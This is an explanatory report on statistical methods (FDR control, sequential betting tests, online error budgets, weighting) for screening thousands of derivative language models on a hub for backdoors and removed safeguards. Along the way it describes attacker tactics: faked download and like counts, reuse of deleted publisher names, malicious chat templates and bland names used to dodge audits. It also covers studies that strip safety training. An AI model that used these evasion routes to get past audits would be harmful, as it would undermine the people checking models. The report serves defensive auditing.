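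The method also fails when many models are harmful. Suppose 7,000 harmless models have scores with a mean of 0, 3,000 harmful ones have a mean of 2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. Using the correct distribution for harmless models, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would flag about 1,340 models, about 1,245 of them harmful. An auditor who instead fitted one bell curve to all 10,000 scores would get a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.36, and no model would be unusual enough under that curve to be flagged.

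Fitting only the central scores reduces this error, but not if most of the population is harmful. If an auditor fitted an empirical null to Cao and colleagues' variants, most of which had weakened safeguards, the safe ones would look unusual. Fitting a separate curve to each family could also hide a fault that all its members inherited. The empirical null is therefore better suited to backdoors, if they are rare, than to weakened safeguards.

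### Has anyone screened derivatives this way?

No published study appears to have applied these methods to a real population of derivatives. Among the closest work, *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) controls the FDR across many possible behaviours of a single model, such as whether its summaries of famous novels are usually too long, rather than across many models.

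Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, come closer to the design an auditor of derivatives would need. They try to identify which documents a developer used to train a model. Each document gets a conformal p-value from a shared set of documents known to be absent from the training data, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure selects the suspicious ones at a 10 per cent FDR. Their experiments use collections of 30 to 100 documents, at least 10 per cent of which were training data. A few hundred reference documents are enough under those conditions, but a hub has far more models, and some harms may be far rarer.

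Niu and colleagues also calculate how much an imperfect reference set can raise the limit on the FDR. If the real scores and an ideal, fully comparable set of scores differ in the probability of any event by at most δ, the limit rises by at most δ. An auditor of documents can keep δ small by withholding some documents from the same source before training, but an auditor of a hub cannot do the same because they did not train the models.

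Astronomers have used a similar procedure on a much larger scale. Mary and Roquain describe a search for faint galaxies with about 3.3 million tests and a reference set of about the same size. The astronomers looked for bright peaks in the data and used the dark troughs, with the sign reversed, as the reference set. This works if random noise produces peaks and troughs of similar size. Suspicion scores for derivatives have no obvious equivalent of a trough, so an auditor would have to build the reference set from real models.

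## When can testing of a model stop, and what if new models keep arriving?

The procedures above require a finished batch with one result per model. But prompts cost money, and a hub that gains about 2,500 models a day never has a finished batch. An auditor can save most of the prompts by using a measure of evidence that stays valid however often it is checked, and stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For new arrivals, an error budget can replace the batch. Each test uses up some of the budget, and each flag restores some.

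### Why checking the p-value after every prompt fails

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to exactly 5 per cent of prompts, the most that the auditor allows. If the auditor sends 100 prompts, calculates one p-value at the end and flags the model if that value is 0.05 or less, the chance of a false flag is 2.8 per cent. If the auditor instead recalculates the p-value after every prompt, and stops and flags the model as soon as that value is 0.05 or less, the chance of a false flag is 8 per cent within seven prompts, 14 per cent within 40 and 18 per cent within 100.

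Each check is another time the harmless model could be flagged by chance, and the auditor never withdraws a flag. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who kept checking forever would be certain to flag the harmless model eventually.

Fixing the number of prompts in advance avoids the problem but requires many prompts. Suppose harmful models give harmful answers to 20 per cent of prompts, and the auditor wants to miss only 5 per cent of these models while flagging no more than one harmless model in 5,000. A fixed test then needs about 110 prompts for every model, even one that has looked harmless from the start.

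### Wald's test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald described a test with two stopping points. After each answer, the auditor divides the probability that a harmful model would give the answers so far by the probability that a harmless one would. This ratio starts at 1. The auditor flags the model if the ratio rises to an upper limit, drops it if the ratio falls to a lower limit, and otherwise sends another prompt.

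With harmful-answer rates of 20 and 5 per cent, the ratio is the e-value from the earlier example. Each harmful answer multiplies it by 4 and each harmless answer by 0.842, so about eight harmless answers cancel one harmful answer.

A suitable upper limit is 5,000, the evidence that each of 20 models needs if an auditor is to flag them together in a batch of 10,000 at a 10 per cent FDR. Logarithms show how long a harmful model takes to get there, because they turn the multiplications into additions. The average change per prompt is

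0.20 × ln 4 + 0.80 × ln 0.842 = 0.140.

The natural logarithm of 5,000 is 8.52, so a harmful model needs about 8.52 / 0.140, or 61 prompts on average. The exact average is a few prompts higher because the last harmful answer usually pushes the ratio somewhat past the limit.

For a harmless model the average change is

0.05 × ln 4 + 0.95 × ln 0.842 = −0.094.

If the lower limit is 0.05, whose logarithm is −3.00, the auditor can drop the model after about 32 prompts on average. A model that gives no harmful answers reaches the lower limit after 18 prompts.

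With 20 harmful models among 10,000, the auditor would send about 320,000 prompts, compared with 1.1 million for the fixed test. Nearly all of the saving comes from dropping harmless models early.

The lower limit of 0.05 keeps the miss rate at or below 5 per cent, but only for models that give harmful answers at least 20 per cent of the time. At a harmful-answer rate of 11 per cent, the ratio tends neither to rise nor to fall. The auditor will usually drop a model with a rate of 8 per cent, even though that exceeds the 5 per cent allowance for harmful answers.

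### Testing by betting

Wald's ratio can also be read as the wealth of an auditor who starts with 1 and bets before each prompt that the answer will be harmful. A harmful answer multiplies the wealth by 4, and a harmless one multiplies it by 0.842. If the model's true rate of harmful answers is 5 per cent, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1. If the true rate is lower, the auditor loses money on average.

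Ville's inequality states that the wealth from such a game has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. Suppose the auditor stops betting on a model once its wealth reaches c. Because the game is fair, no stopping rule can raise the average wealth above 1. If a share P of harmless models reached c, they alone would contribute at least cP to that average, so P cannot exceed 1/c. At most one harmless model in 5,000 will therefore ever reach a wealth of 5,000, however many prompts the auditor sends.

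The limit on missed models follows from the same argument. If the true rate is 20 per cent, 1 divided by the wealth behaves like the wealth from a fair game, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, the point where the auditor drops the model.

Betting also frees the auditor from having to guess how harmful a harmful model will be. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, give the general rule:

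new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λZ).

Z measures how far the answer differs from what a harmless model would give on average, and λ is the size of the bet. If Z is 0.95 for a harmful answer and −0.05 for a harmless one, Wald's test is equivalent to betting λ = 3.16 every time. But the auditor may change λ after each answer, as long as each bet depends only on earlier answers. Larger bets suit a model that has already given many harmful answers, and smaller ones a model whose rate of harmful answers seems only slightly too high.

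The guarantee assumes that the auditor draws the prompts at random.

*Example: A list of 500 prompts begins with 40 questions about locks. A model gives harmful answers to 20 of these and to nothing else, so its overall rate is 4 per cent. An auditor who works down the list in order reaches a wealth of 5,000 before asking about any other subject.*

Shuffling the list first would prevent this false flag.

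### Comparing a derivative with its base

Richter and colleagues used betting for the behavioural-shift test described earlier. The test sends the same prompt to the original and the fine-tuned model, and scores each answer for toxicity from 0 to 1. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier prompts how the two models' scores differ. The wealth is then multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε),

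where b is the original's score, b′ is the fine-tuned model's score and ε is the tolerance. The researchers flagged a model when its wealth reached 20, which limits the false positive rate to 5 per cent.

In this formula, the tolerance ε reduces the wealth at every prompt. At the strictest setting above zero, ε = 0.0038, it reduces the wealth by about a third over 100 prompts. At the most generous setting, ε = 0.076, it divides the wealth by about 2,000 over the same number, so the wealth can grow only if the change in behaviour is large.

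Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral chat models to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each. With no tolerance, the test flagged even the least altered Llama versions in almost 80 per cent of runs within 2,000 prompts. More heavily altered versions took fewer prompts. When the researchers compared each original with itself, the test flagged a difference in fewer than 5 per cent of runs, even after 4,000 prompts. In a separate test of translation quality, about 100 prompts were enough to distinguish Llama from a much better translator in nearly every run.

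The tolerance is hard to apply because it refers to the largest average difference that a network like φ could find between the two models' scores. This quantity has no everyday meaning, and the auditor has to estimate it. At two tolerance settings that should have allowed one of the fine-tuned models to pass, the test wrongly flagged it in 3 of 24 runs. That is 12.5 per cent, above the intended 5 per cent, although chance could explain the difference.

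A wealth of 20 is only as strong as a p-value of 0.05, which is too weak for screening a hub. Raising the threshold to 5,000 takes nearly three times as many prompts if wealth keeps growing at the same rate.

### Choosing the next prompt after seeing the last answer

People who test a model by hand rarely pick prompts at random. After two harmful answers about fraud, most would ask about fraud again. Their prompts then no longer represent ordinary use, so they can't use the results to estimate the overall rate of harmful answers.

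Zhou and colleagues solve this by changing the null hypothesis to the claim that the model meets the required standard on every group of prompts that makes up at least, say, 5 per cent of the total. If that is true, no bet against any such group is favourable, so Ville's inequality still holds when the auditor switches between groups. The auditor must choose the group first and then draw a prompt from it at random, rather than write the most provocative prompt imaginable.

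One experiment simulated a model that had become worse at chemistry questions. An auditor who already knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 answers to prove the decline. The researchers also built an automatic auditor, which predicts after each answer where the model is most likely to fail. It needed more answers than the informed auditor but found faults far more often than sampling plans fixed in advance.

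They then audited a system that uses a language model to extract social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88 per cent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across 28 categories. The automatic auditor concentrated on the weakest categories without access to the category labels. Some audits reached a conclusion after about 20 observations. These experiments also used a wealth threshold of 20, so an auditor who required a wealth of 5,000 should expect to need nearly 60 observations instead of 20.

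Passing such an audit shows only that the auditor's search did not find a fault. Zhou and colleagues offer a separate test for declaring a pass, and prove that this test cannot do better than guessing until the auditor has used up a search budget chosen in advance. In their experiments, auditors with weak search strategies often passed faulty models.

Records of earlier models might also help an auditor choose prompts. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses such records to predict which questions a new model will get right, and uses those predictions to choose the next question. Its method produces a confidence sequence, a range of plausible values for the model's average score that remains valid after every answer. The method runs a separate betting test against each possible average and keeps those not yet rejected. Applied to harmful answers,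 it would let an auditor stop once the whole range lies above or below the limit.

On simulated question sets, no method of choosing questions was best in every case, and random selection sometimes beat the adaptive methods. Predictions helped least when the new model differed from the earlier ones. Auditors are most concerned about derivatives that differ from their siblings, so random prompts seem the safer choice for a first test.

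### Merging evidence from several streams

An auditor may want to test several streams of answers together, such as ten categories of harm in one model or ten members of one family. Bharti and colleagues compare four ways to merge the streams' wealth: the highest, the average, the product, and a "balanced" rule that averages the average and the product. For a 5 per cent false positive rate, the merged wealth must reach 20. If the auditor takes the highest of ten streams, the threshold rises to 200, because any of the ten could reach 20 by chance.

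| Wealth in the ten streams | Highest | Average | Product | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 in one, 0.5 in each of the others | 500 (flag) | 50 (flag) | 0.98 (no flag) | 26 (flag) |
| 2 in every stream | 2 (no flag) | 2 (no flag) | 1,024 (flag) | 513 (flag) |

The highest and the average work well when one stream contains nearly all the evidence, while the product is better suited to many streams that each contain a little. With the product, a few harmless streams can cancel the evidence from a single harmful one. In simulations with 250 streams, the product raised no flag within 1,000 steps when 1 per cent of the streams were faulty. When 75 per cent were faulty, it raised one within about 50 steps, sooner than the highest or the average. The balanced rule came close to the best method in both cases.

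The product is risky for related models because it needs streams with independent errors. Suppose an auditor sends the same prompts at the same settings to two identical copies of a harmless model, and both give the same answers. Each harmful answer then multiplies the product by 16, and each harmless answer multiplies it by 0.71. With a harmful rate of 5 per cent, the average multiplier is 1.47 instead of 1, so the bet is no longer fair and the auditor may soon flag a harmless family. The balanced rule has the same weakness, but the average remains valid however the streams are related.

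All four rules test only whether at least one stream is bad. To find out which streams are bad, the auditor can apply the batch procedure for e-values to the separate streams. This would identify the bad stream in the table's first row but none in the second, where no single stream has enough evidence.

### Dividing prompts among many models

So far the auditor has tested each model until it reached a limit. Alternatively, the auditor can keep all the models under test and decide after every answer which one to question next. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, by analogy with a gambler trying to find which slot machines ("one-armed bandits") pay best.

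Jamieson and Jain (2018), in *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control*, propose the following method:

1. Send one prompt to every model.
2. Add a margin for chance error to each model's observed harmful rate. The margin shrinks as answers accumulate.
3. Send the next prompt to the unflagged model with the highest total.
4. Recalculate the p-values, using a kind that stays valid under repeated checking, and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.
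5. Set aside any flagged models and return to step 2.

The auditor gives more prompts to models that look harmful or that the auditor still knows little about. In simulations, this method found 95 per cent of the targets with at most about a third of the samples that equal allocation needed. A large platform for testing website designs has adopted a version of it.

Choosing models adaptively makes their p-values depend on one another, which weakens the usual guarantee. To prove that the FDR stays below 5 per cent, Jamieson and Jain must run the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at about 0.12 per cent. They recommend using the full 5 per cent in practice, because they believe the stricter level is needed only because of their method of proof.

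Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, close this gap with e-values. They score each model by its average growth in log wealth per prompt, add random noise that shrinks as answers accumulate, and question the model with the highest noisy score. The FDR guarantee holds no matter when the auditor stops, and the procedure never withdraws a flag, which matters if the auditor has already told a publisher about a flagged model.

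Bandit methods save prompts, but when the money runs out, the harmful models still unflagged will mostly be those whose harmful rate is just above the limit. The number of prompts a model needs grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between its harmful rate and the limit. With a limit of 5 per cent, a model at 6.5 per cent needs roughly 100 times as many prompts as one at 20 per cent.

The auditor also can never announce that the search is complete because, as Jamieson and Jain point out, some model could always exceed the limit by an amount too small to detect. The auditor can say at most that any harmful model still unflagged exceeds the limit by no more than a certain margin. Wald's test can clear models only because it allows the auditor to ignore those between 5 and 20 per cent.

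Even with better allocation, testing the harmless majority still takes many prompts. Lin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the prompts needed by any method with the same guarantees. For the rates in Wald's example and a 5 per cent chance of missing anything, their formula implies roughly 30 prompts per harmless model, about as many as Wald's test uses.

### An error budget for new uploads

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once. An auditor could rerun it every day on a growing list, but new results might then reverse old decisions. With online methods, the auditor can make a final decision about each model as it arrives, without needing to know how many more will follow.

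The simplest online method divides a fixed error budget among all future tests. With a budget of 10 per cent, the cut-offs for all future models must add up to no more than 0.10. They soon become so small that the auditor can flag almost nothing.

Dean Foster and Robert Stine's alpha-investing, introduced in 2008, lets the auditor earn some of the budget back. According to Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, the budget changes with each test as follows:

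new budget = old budget − cost of the test + reward if the test raises a flag.

A flag earns a reward because it makes the list longer, and a longer list can contain more false flags at the same FDR.

A later method, LORD++, sets the cut-off for model number t from the positions of earlier flags. If α is the target FDR, w₀ is the starting budget and τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the positions of the flagged models, then

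cut-off = w₀γ(t) + (α − w₀)γ(t − τ₁) + α[γ(t − τ₂) + γ(t − τ₃) + …].

The γ values are fractions that add up to 1 and determine how quickly the auditor uses up each amount. The first flag adds a smaller amount than later ones because, if it is a mistake, the list has no earlier flags to lower the proportion of mistakes.

The table uses an α of 0.10, a w₀ of 0.05 and γ values of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

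| Model | Cut-off | p-value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0250 | 0.400 | Pass |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.008 | Flag |
| 3 | 0.0313 | 0.200 | Pass |
| 4 | 0.0156 | 0.012 | Flag |
| 5 | 0.0578 | 0.600 | Pass |
| 6 | 0.0289 | 0.020 | Flag |

The sixth model, with a p-value of 0.020, would not have been flagged if it had been tested fourth. If none of the next nine models is flagged, the cut-off for the 16th falls to about 0.0001. Robertson and colleagues recommend γ values that shrink much more slowly than these.

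LORD++ controls the FDR by keeping the sum of all cut-offs so far at or below α times the number of flags (or α itself before the first flag). After six models and three flags, the sum is 0.171, which is below the limit of 0.10 × 3, or 0.30. When a harm is rare, this rule forces the cut-offs to be small. If the auditor flags one upload in 500, the average cut-off cannot exceed 0.10/500, or 0.0002. The same limit applied to 20 flags in a batch of 10,000, so an auditor who ranks models against a reference set still needs thousands of clean models in that set.

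Two further methods waste less of the budget. *SAFFRON* (2018) introduced a version of LORD that draws on the budget only for tests with high p-values, such as those above 0.5. This preserves the budget if many models are harmful, because harmful models rarely have high p-values. A later method, ADDIS, also ignores the very highest p-values. It suits tests with a tolerance, in which most harmless models have p-values near 1.

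In simulations by Robertson and colleagues, SAFFRON found more true positives than LORD++ when more than about 5 per cent of the cases were real. LORD++ always found fewer true positives than the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and was little better than a fixed budget when real cases were very rare. Online methods are therefore more promising for weakened safeguards than for backdoors.

These guarantees normally require independent p-values. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) extends them to p-values that tend to rise and fall together if they are close in the sequence. That could cover a publisher who uploads 20 similar adapters in an afternoon. Whether it covers a reference set the auditor reuses for years is less clear, since an unrepresentative set would affect every test.

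An auditor can also misuse the budget without breaking any rule.

*Example: An auditor tests 50 models with "uncensored" in their names, flags them all correctly and earns a large budget. The auditor spends it on flagging five ordinary models on weak evidence. All five flags are false, yet only 9 per cent of the list is wrong.*

Separate budgets for openly modified models and for the rest would prevent this.

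Online methods combine easily with betting. If a model's wealth has peaked at 50, then 1/50, or 0.02, is a valid p-value no matter when the auditor stops. The auditor needs a wealth of 1/0.0289, or about 35, to flag the sixth model in the table. A model with a harmful rate of 20 per cent reaches that wealth after about 25 prompts.

### Retesting when a model changes

The malicious chat templates activated after upload showed why changed models need retesting, but not every change affects a test result. If a new commit changes only the model card, the hashes of the other files stay the same and the old result is still valid. If it changes the weights, the template or any other file that affects the answers, the auditor should start a new test with a wealth of 1 and allocate part of the error budget to it.

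If nothing has changed and the auditor wants more evidence, the test should continue from the old wealth, because each restart would create another opportunity for a false flag. With a threshold of 20, ten fresh starts could give a harmless model up to a 40 per cent chance of being falsely flagged (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The auditor should therefore record the wealth alongside the hashes.

An outsider can't check the hash of a model behind a company's interface, so the auditor has to keep sending prompts to detect changes. Ordinary betting reacts slowly to a late change, because the auditor's wealth shrinks while the model is harmless. In Wald's example, if a model became harmful after 1,000 harmless prompts, the auditor would need about 670 more just to bring the wealth back to 1.

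Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, avoid this by adding a new stake of 1 before every observation:

new total = (1 + old total) × multiplier.

At least one stake then begins close to the moment of change, so the total would reach 5,000 within about 61 prompts of a model turning harmful. Their monitors can learn what normal text looks like from a sample, so they do not need a fixed limit such as 5 per cent. In the experiments, 30 examples were enough to keep false alarms under control.

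The guarantee is weaker than that of a single test, because a monitor that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm. A threshold of 5,000 ensures only that the first false alarm takes at least 5,000 prompts on average. An auditor who sent one prompt an hour to each of 10,000 harmless models could therefore expect up to two false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold to 500,000 would cut that limit to about one every two days, while detecting a newly harmful model would take about 94 hours instead of 61.

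## Which models should be tested first, and how should a budget be divided?

An auditor should start with the models where each dollar of testing is likely to prevent the most harm. These are often popular models with no warning signs, because a fault in one would affect many people. But most signals for ranking models are weak or easy to fake, so part of the budget should go to models chosen at random.

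### A rule for ranking tests

The expected harm that a test prevents, per dollar, is

The models to test first are those with the highest value of (probability that the model is harmful × probability that the test detects the harm × damage if the test misses it) / cost of the test.

The table applies this rule to four invented models. One point of damage is the harm done when one person uses an ordinary harmful model.

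| Model | Chance it is harmful | Chance of detection | Damage if missed | Cost | Harm prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular compressed chat model, no warning signs | 0.05% | 90% | 200,000 | $2 | 45 |
| Widely used coding model, possible backdoor | 1% | 5% | 50,000 | $2 | 12.5 |
| Very large fine-tune from a new account | 2% | 90% | 20,000 | $60 | 6 |
| Obscure model with several warning signs | 20% | 90% | 50 | $2 | 4.5 |

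The obscure model is 400 times as likely to be harmful as the popular one, but a dollar spent testing it prevents only a tenth as much harm. Testing the very large model would prevent the most harm in total, 360 points on average, but the auditor could run 30 of the cheaper tests for the same money.

The coding model scores poorly because ordinary prompts rarely set off a backdoor. If a $10 scan of its weights had a 50 per cent chance of finding the backdoor, the harm prevented per dollar would double to 25. The auditor should therefore rank combinations of a model and a test, because the value of testing a model can depend on which test is used.

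The estimated chance that a model is harmful is the least reliable part of the calculation. If the popular model's chance were 0.005 per cent instead of 0.05, it would tie with the obscure one for last place. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities to within a factor of ten, so sorting models into a few broad tiers makes more sense than following the exact order.

Damage should include only harm that a flag could still prevent. A flag on a model called "uncensored" protects few people, so the same weights under a harmless-sounding name should be much higher in the testing order.

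### What the signals are worth

Downloads are the usual measure of a model's reach. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) found that about 30 of Hugging Face's two million models, or 0.0015 per cent, accounted for 95 per cent of downloads. More than 90 per cent of models had 15 or fewer downloads a month. An auditor could examine the few hundred most downloaded models thoroughly, but download counts are little help in ranking the rest.

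Download counts are also unreliable. *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that bots and automated pipelines download some models repeatedly, while a company that copies a model to its own servers may count as one download however many people use it. Likes are a more deliberate sign of interest, but few models have them. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 967,002 models that were at least six months old and at least 300 megabytes, and only 7 per cent had two or more likes. Among that 7 per cent, the rank correlation between downloads and likes was 0.36.

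Attackers can fake both download and like counts. In May, a copy of an OpenAI model that spread password-stealing software gained 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer found that 657 of them came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns, one of which was a first name, a surname and three digits. An auditor who ranked models by downloads would still have noticed this one if the ranking was updated every few hours rather than every month. To avoid an audit, an attacker could spread the same model over many accounts, each with few downloads.

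A model's descendants add to its reach. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Other accounts had made about 1,800 copies of one publisher's 192 originals. These copies stay online even if Hugging Face removes the original, so an auditor should add up the downloads of the original and its copies, and test the original first.

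Even that total leaves out other websites. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used uncensored models. Of these, 43 per cent mentioned Ollama in their documentation and only 14 per cent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

An attacker can also manipulate counts of descendants by uploading dozens of copies of a harmless model to make it look important. The largest copying service had made 2,905 of the compressed copies and takes requests from the public, so an attacker could ask it to convert a harmful model, which would then appear under the service's well-known name.

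The capability of the base model affects how much damage a derivative without safeguards could do. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, removed the safeguards from Llama and Qwen models of different sizes. The researchers, at the non-profit FAR.AI, estimated each model's dangerous capability as

share of dangerous requests it complies with × share of related science questions it answers correctly.

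The safety gap is the amount by which this product rises when someone removes the safeguards. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of requests about biological weapons, while the altered ones complied with up to 95 per cent. Removing the safeguards hardly changed what the models knew. Their accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55 per cent for the model with one billion weights to about 85 per cent for the one with 405 billion. If both complied with 95 per cent of requests, they would score 0.52 and 0.81, up from less than 0.05.

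The gap grew with size in both model families. The scores probably understate the difference, because the questions were multiple choice with four options. The smallest model scored 30 points above guessing, and the largest scored 60 above. However, the questions were harmless stand-ins for knowledge about weapons, and two families are too few to establish a general rule.

The computing needed to test a model grows even faster with size. A model with 405 billion weights needs roughly 400 times as much computing per word as one with a billion, so if it could do only twice the damage, the ranking rule would put the small model first. Large models should be tested first if damage rises steeply once a model knows enough to give real help with a weapon, but this measure cannot show whether that happens. Size is at least hard to fake, because anyone can count the weights in a file. It matters less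 for backdoors, since even a small coding model can insert a security flaw.

A publisher's history helps an auditor find uncensored models only if that publisher has made one before. 10a Labs found that 22 publishers made 31 per cent of the uncensored originals it identified. But 61 per cent of the publishers, who numbered at least 1,055, had made only one. An auditor who tested only publishers with a known uncensored model would miss all of these roughly 640 models, nearly a fifth of the total.

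An attacker can also take over another publisher's good reputation. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. They registered abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still listed and uploaded their own models under them. When the services deployed those models, the researchers gained access to the machines running them. Google now checks daily for models whose publishers have disappeared. An auditor should attach a publisher's history to the account's permanent ID number and treat a new owner as a new publisher.

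Missing documentation is too common to help much in choosing which models to test first. About a third of all models have no model card. Even if two-thirds of harmful models had none, a missing card would only double a model's chance of being harmful, for example from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. Wu and colleagues found that popular models have longer cards, so a short card may just mean that few people use the model.

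A detailed model card doesn't guarantee safety either. Han and Takahashi tested one Llama derivative that had been trained on a content-safety dataset, which its card described. It scored 14 points below the official chat model on safety, while another derivative with no safety information on its card scored 6 points above it. An attacker can also easily fake a card by copying another model's, as happened in May.

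Searching names and tags works best for finding models whose publishers are open about what they have done. 10a Labs used 55 search terms and a list of prolific publishers to find 17,727 candidates, and a language model judged that 12,360 of them (70 per cent) were connected with removing safeguards. A publisher can avoid such a search by choosing a bland name. An auditor can also look for models from other accounts whose names closely resemble a popular model's. That check takes almost no effort and would have picked out the fake OpenAI model.

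### How one study chose its models

Working from a snapshot of Hugging Face taken in January 2026, Han and Takahashi narrowed 2,688 derivatives of four small base models to a test set. Their selection shows what a filter based on documentation leaves out:

1. They chose the four bases with the most fine-tunes among recent text models with one to two billion weights.
2. They collected every derivative tagged as a fine-tune or adapter of those bases, which gave 2,688 models.
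3. They kept the 1,298 whose cards contained words about fine-tuning or safety.
4. A language model checked whether each card described the task, the training method, the dataset and any safety measures. Only 65 cards described all four.
5. They picked a varied set by hand from the better-documented models, and later dropped two of the four bases.

The main test covered 11 derivatives and three official models, using up to 12,538 prompts per model. Testing all 2,688 derivatives the same way would have taken about 34 million prompts.

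The method suited its purpose of comparing different kinds of fine-tuning, but it would work badly as a search for hidden harm. The third step removed more than half of the models because their model cards lacked information, and it kept 71 per cent of the Gemma derivatives but only 29 per cent of the DeepSeek ones. The search also left out merges, compressed copies and any model whose publisher had not named its parent.

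*Example: Twenty of the 2,688 derivatives have backdoors, and their publishers wrote one-line cards. All twenty drop out at the third step, before anyone has sent them a prompt.*

### Using suspicion to set the cut-offs

Signals can also affect how much evidence the auditor requires before flagging a model. In the weighted version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the auditor gives each model a weight, divides its p-value by that weight and runs the procedure as usual. Gui, Tosteson and Borsuk (2012), in *Weighted multiple testing procedures for genomic studies*, trace the method to Christopher Genovese, Kathryn Roeder and Larry Wasserman, who proved in 2006 that it still controls the false discovery rate. According to *Computation and application of tissue-specific gene set weights*, this guarantee requires that the weights average 1 and be independent of the harmless models' p-values.

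Suppose the auditor considers 1,000 of 10,000 models suspicious and gives each a weight of 5.5. The other 9,000 each get a weight of 0.5, so the average is 1. The table shows what is needed to flag a model on a list of 20 at a 10 per cent FDR. Its last row applies to tests that rank a suspect against clean reference models.

| | No weights | Suspicious models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
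| Highest p-value allowed | 0.0002 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| Reference models needed | 4,999 | 909 | 9,999 |

Weighting makes a harmless model in the suspicious group 5.5 times as likely to end up on the list, and one outside the group half as likely. Because the weights average 1, the expected number of false flags in the whole batch does not increase. Weighting helps most with rare harms, where the reference set is often too small. *Improving Power of Genome-Wide Association Studies with Weighted False Discovery Rate Control* (Lin and Lee, 2012) notes that FDR control may be little better than the Bonferroni correction when few cases are real, and that weighting is a promising remedy.

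The auditor must fix the weights before seeing any test results.

*Example: A harmless model gets a p-value of 0.0008, which is too high to flag. The auditor then notices that its publisher is new, raises its weight to 5.5 and flags it. If the auditor looks for an excuse every time a p-value is nearly low enough, the false discovery rate can rise well above 10 per cent.*

Even weights that are fixed early may be connected to the results. Suppose the auditor gives extra weight to adapters with unusual parameter changes, then tests them with a detector that also reacts to such changes. Harmless adapters made with an odd training method would get both a high weight and a low p-value. Weights based on names or publishers are less likely to cause this problem.

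The weights help only if they tend to be higher for harmful models. If the auditor's suspicions are wrong and all the harmful models are in the larger group, each needs a p-value half as high as before to be flagged, which is a modest loss. In simulations that Gui and colleagues describe, poorly chosen groups also reduce sensitivity only slightly. A weight of zero is more dangerous because the procedure can then never flag the model, as *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) makes explicit.

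Testing only the most suspicious models is an extreme form of weighting, according to *Weighted mining of massive collections of p-values by convex optimization* (2016). If the auditor tests 1,000 of the 10,000 models, each of those gets a weight of 10 and each of the rest gets zero. Dividing each tested model's p-value by 10 gives the same result as running the ordinary procedure on the 1,000 alone. An auditor who chooses models from their metadata therefore need not correct for the 9,000 untested models, but cannot find any harmful models among them.

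Weights can reflect how much damage a model could do as well as how suspicious it is. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) notes that an analyst may use weights simply to prioritize some hypotheses. It also confirms that the false discovery rate guarantee holds under positive regression dependence, a condition that p-values from a shared reference set usually meet.

### A three-stage programme for 10,000 models

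Suppose that 20 of 10,000 models have hidden harms. The auditor runs cheap checks on all of them, and more expensive tests on those that still look suspicious:

1. **File and weight checks** cost $0.10 per model. The auditor combines the results with the signals above and keeps the 1,000 highest-ranked models, which include 75 per cent of the harmful ones.
2. **A short behavioural test** costs $3 per model, with 80 per cent sensitivity and a 5 per cent false positive rate.
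3. **A deep audit** costs $100 per model and includes a search for triggers and a person who reads the answers. It has 90 per cent sensitivity and a 2 per cent false positive rate.

These figures are assumptions, and so is the independence of the errors at different stages. The results are rounded to whole models.

| Stage | Models tested | Total cost | Harmful models kept | Harmful models lost | Harmless models still flagged |
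|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File and weight checks | 10,000 | $1,000 | 15 | 5 | 985 |
| Short behavioural test | 1,000 | $3,000 | 12 | 3 | 49 |
| Deep audit | 61 | $6,100 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

The programme costs $10,100 and ends with about 12 flags, 11 of them correct. It misses nine of the 20 harmful models. If the auditor skipped the first stage and gave every model the short test, the programme would find about 14 harmful models instead of 11, but 515 models would need a deep audit and the total cost would rise to $81,500.

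More than half of the harmful models that are missed are lost at the first stage, so the auditor might consider keeping 2,000 models after that stage instead of 1,000. Suppose the extra 1,000 included two of the five harmful models that the first stage had lost. Testing the extra 1,000 would cost about $8,150 and find 1.4 more harmful models on average, or $5,700 for each. The original programme cost about $940 for each harmful model found. Whether the extra testing is worth the money depends on the damage those models could do.

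How a model is tested should depend on what earlier checks find. A model whose files contain malicious code should go straight to the deep audit, because its answers may be normal. If the weight check suggests a trigger, the short test should include that trigger.

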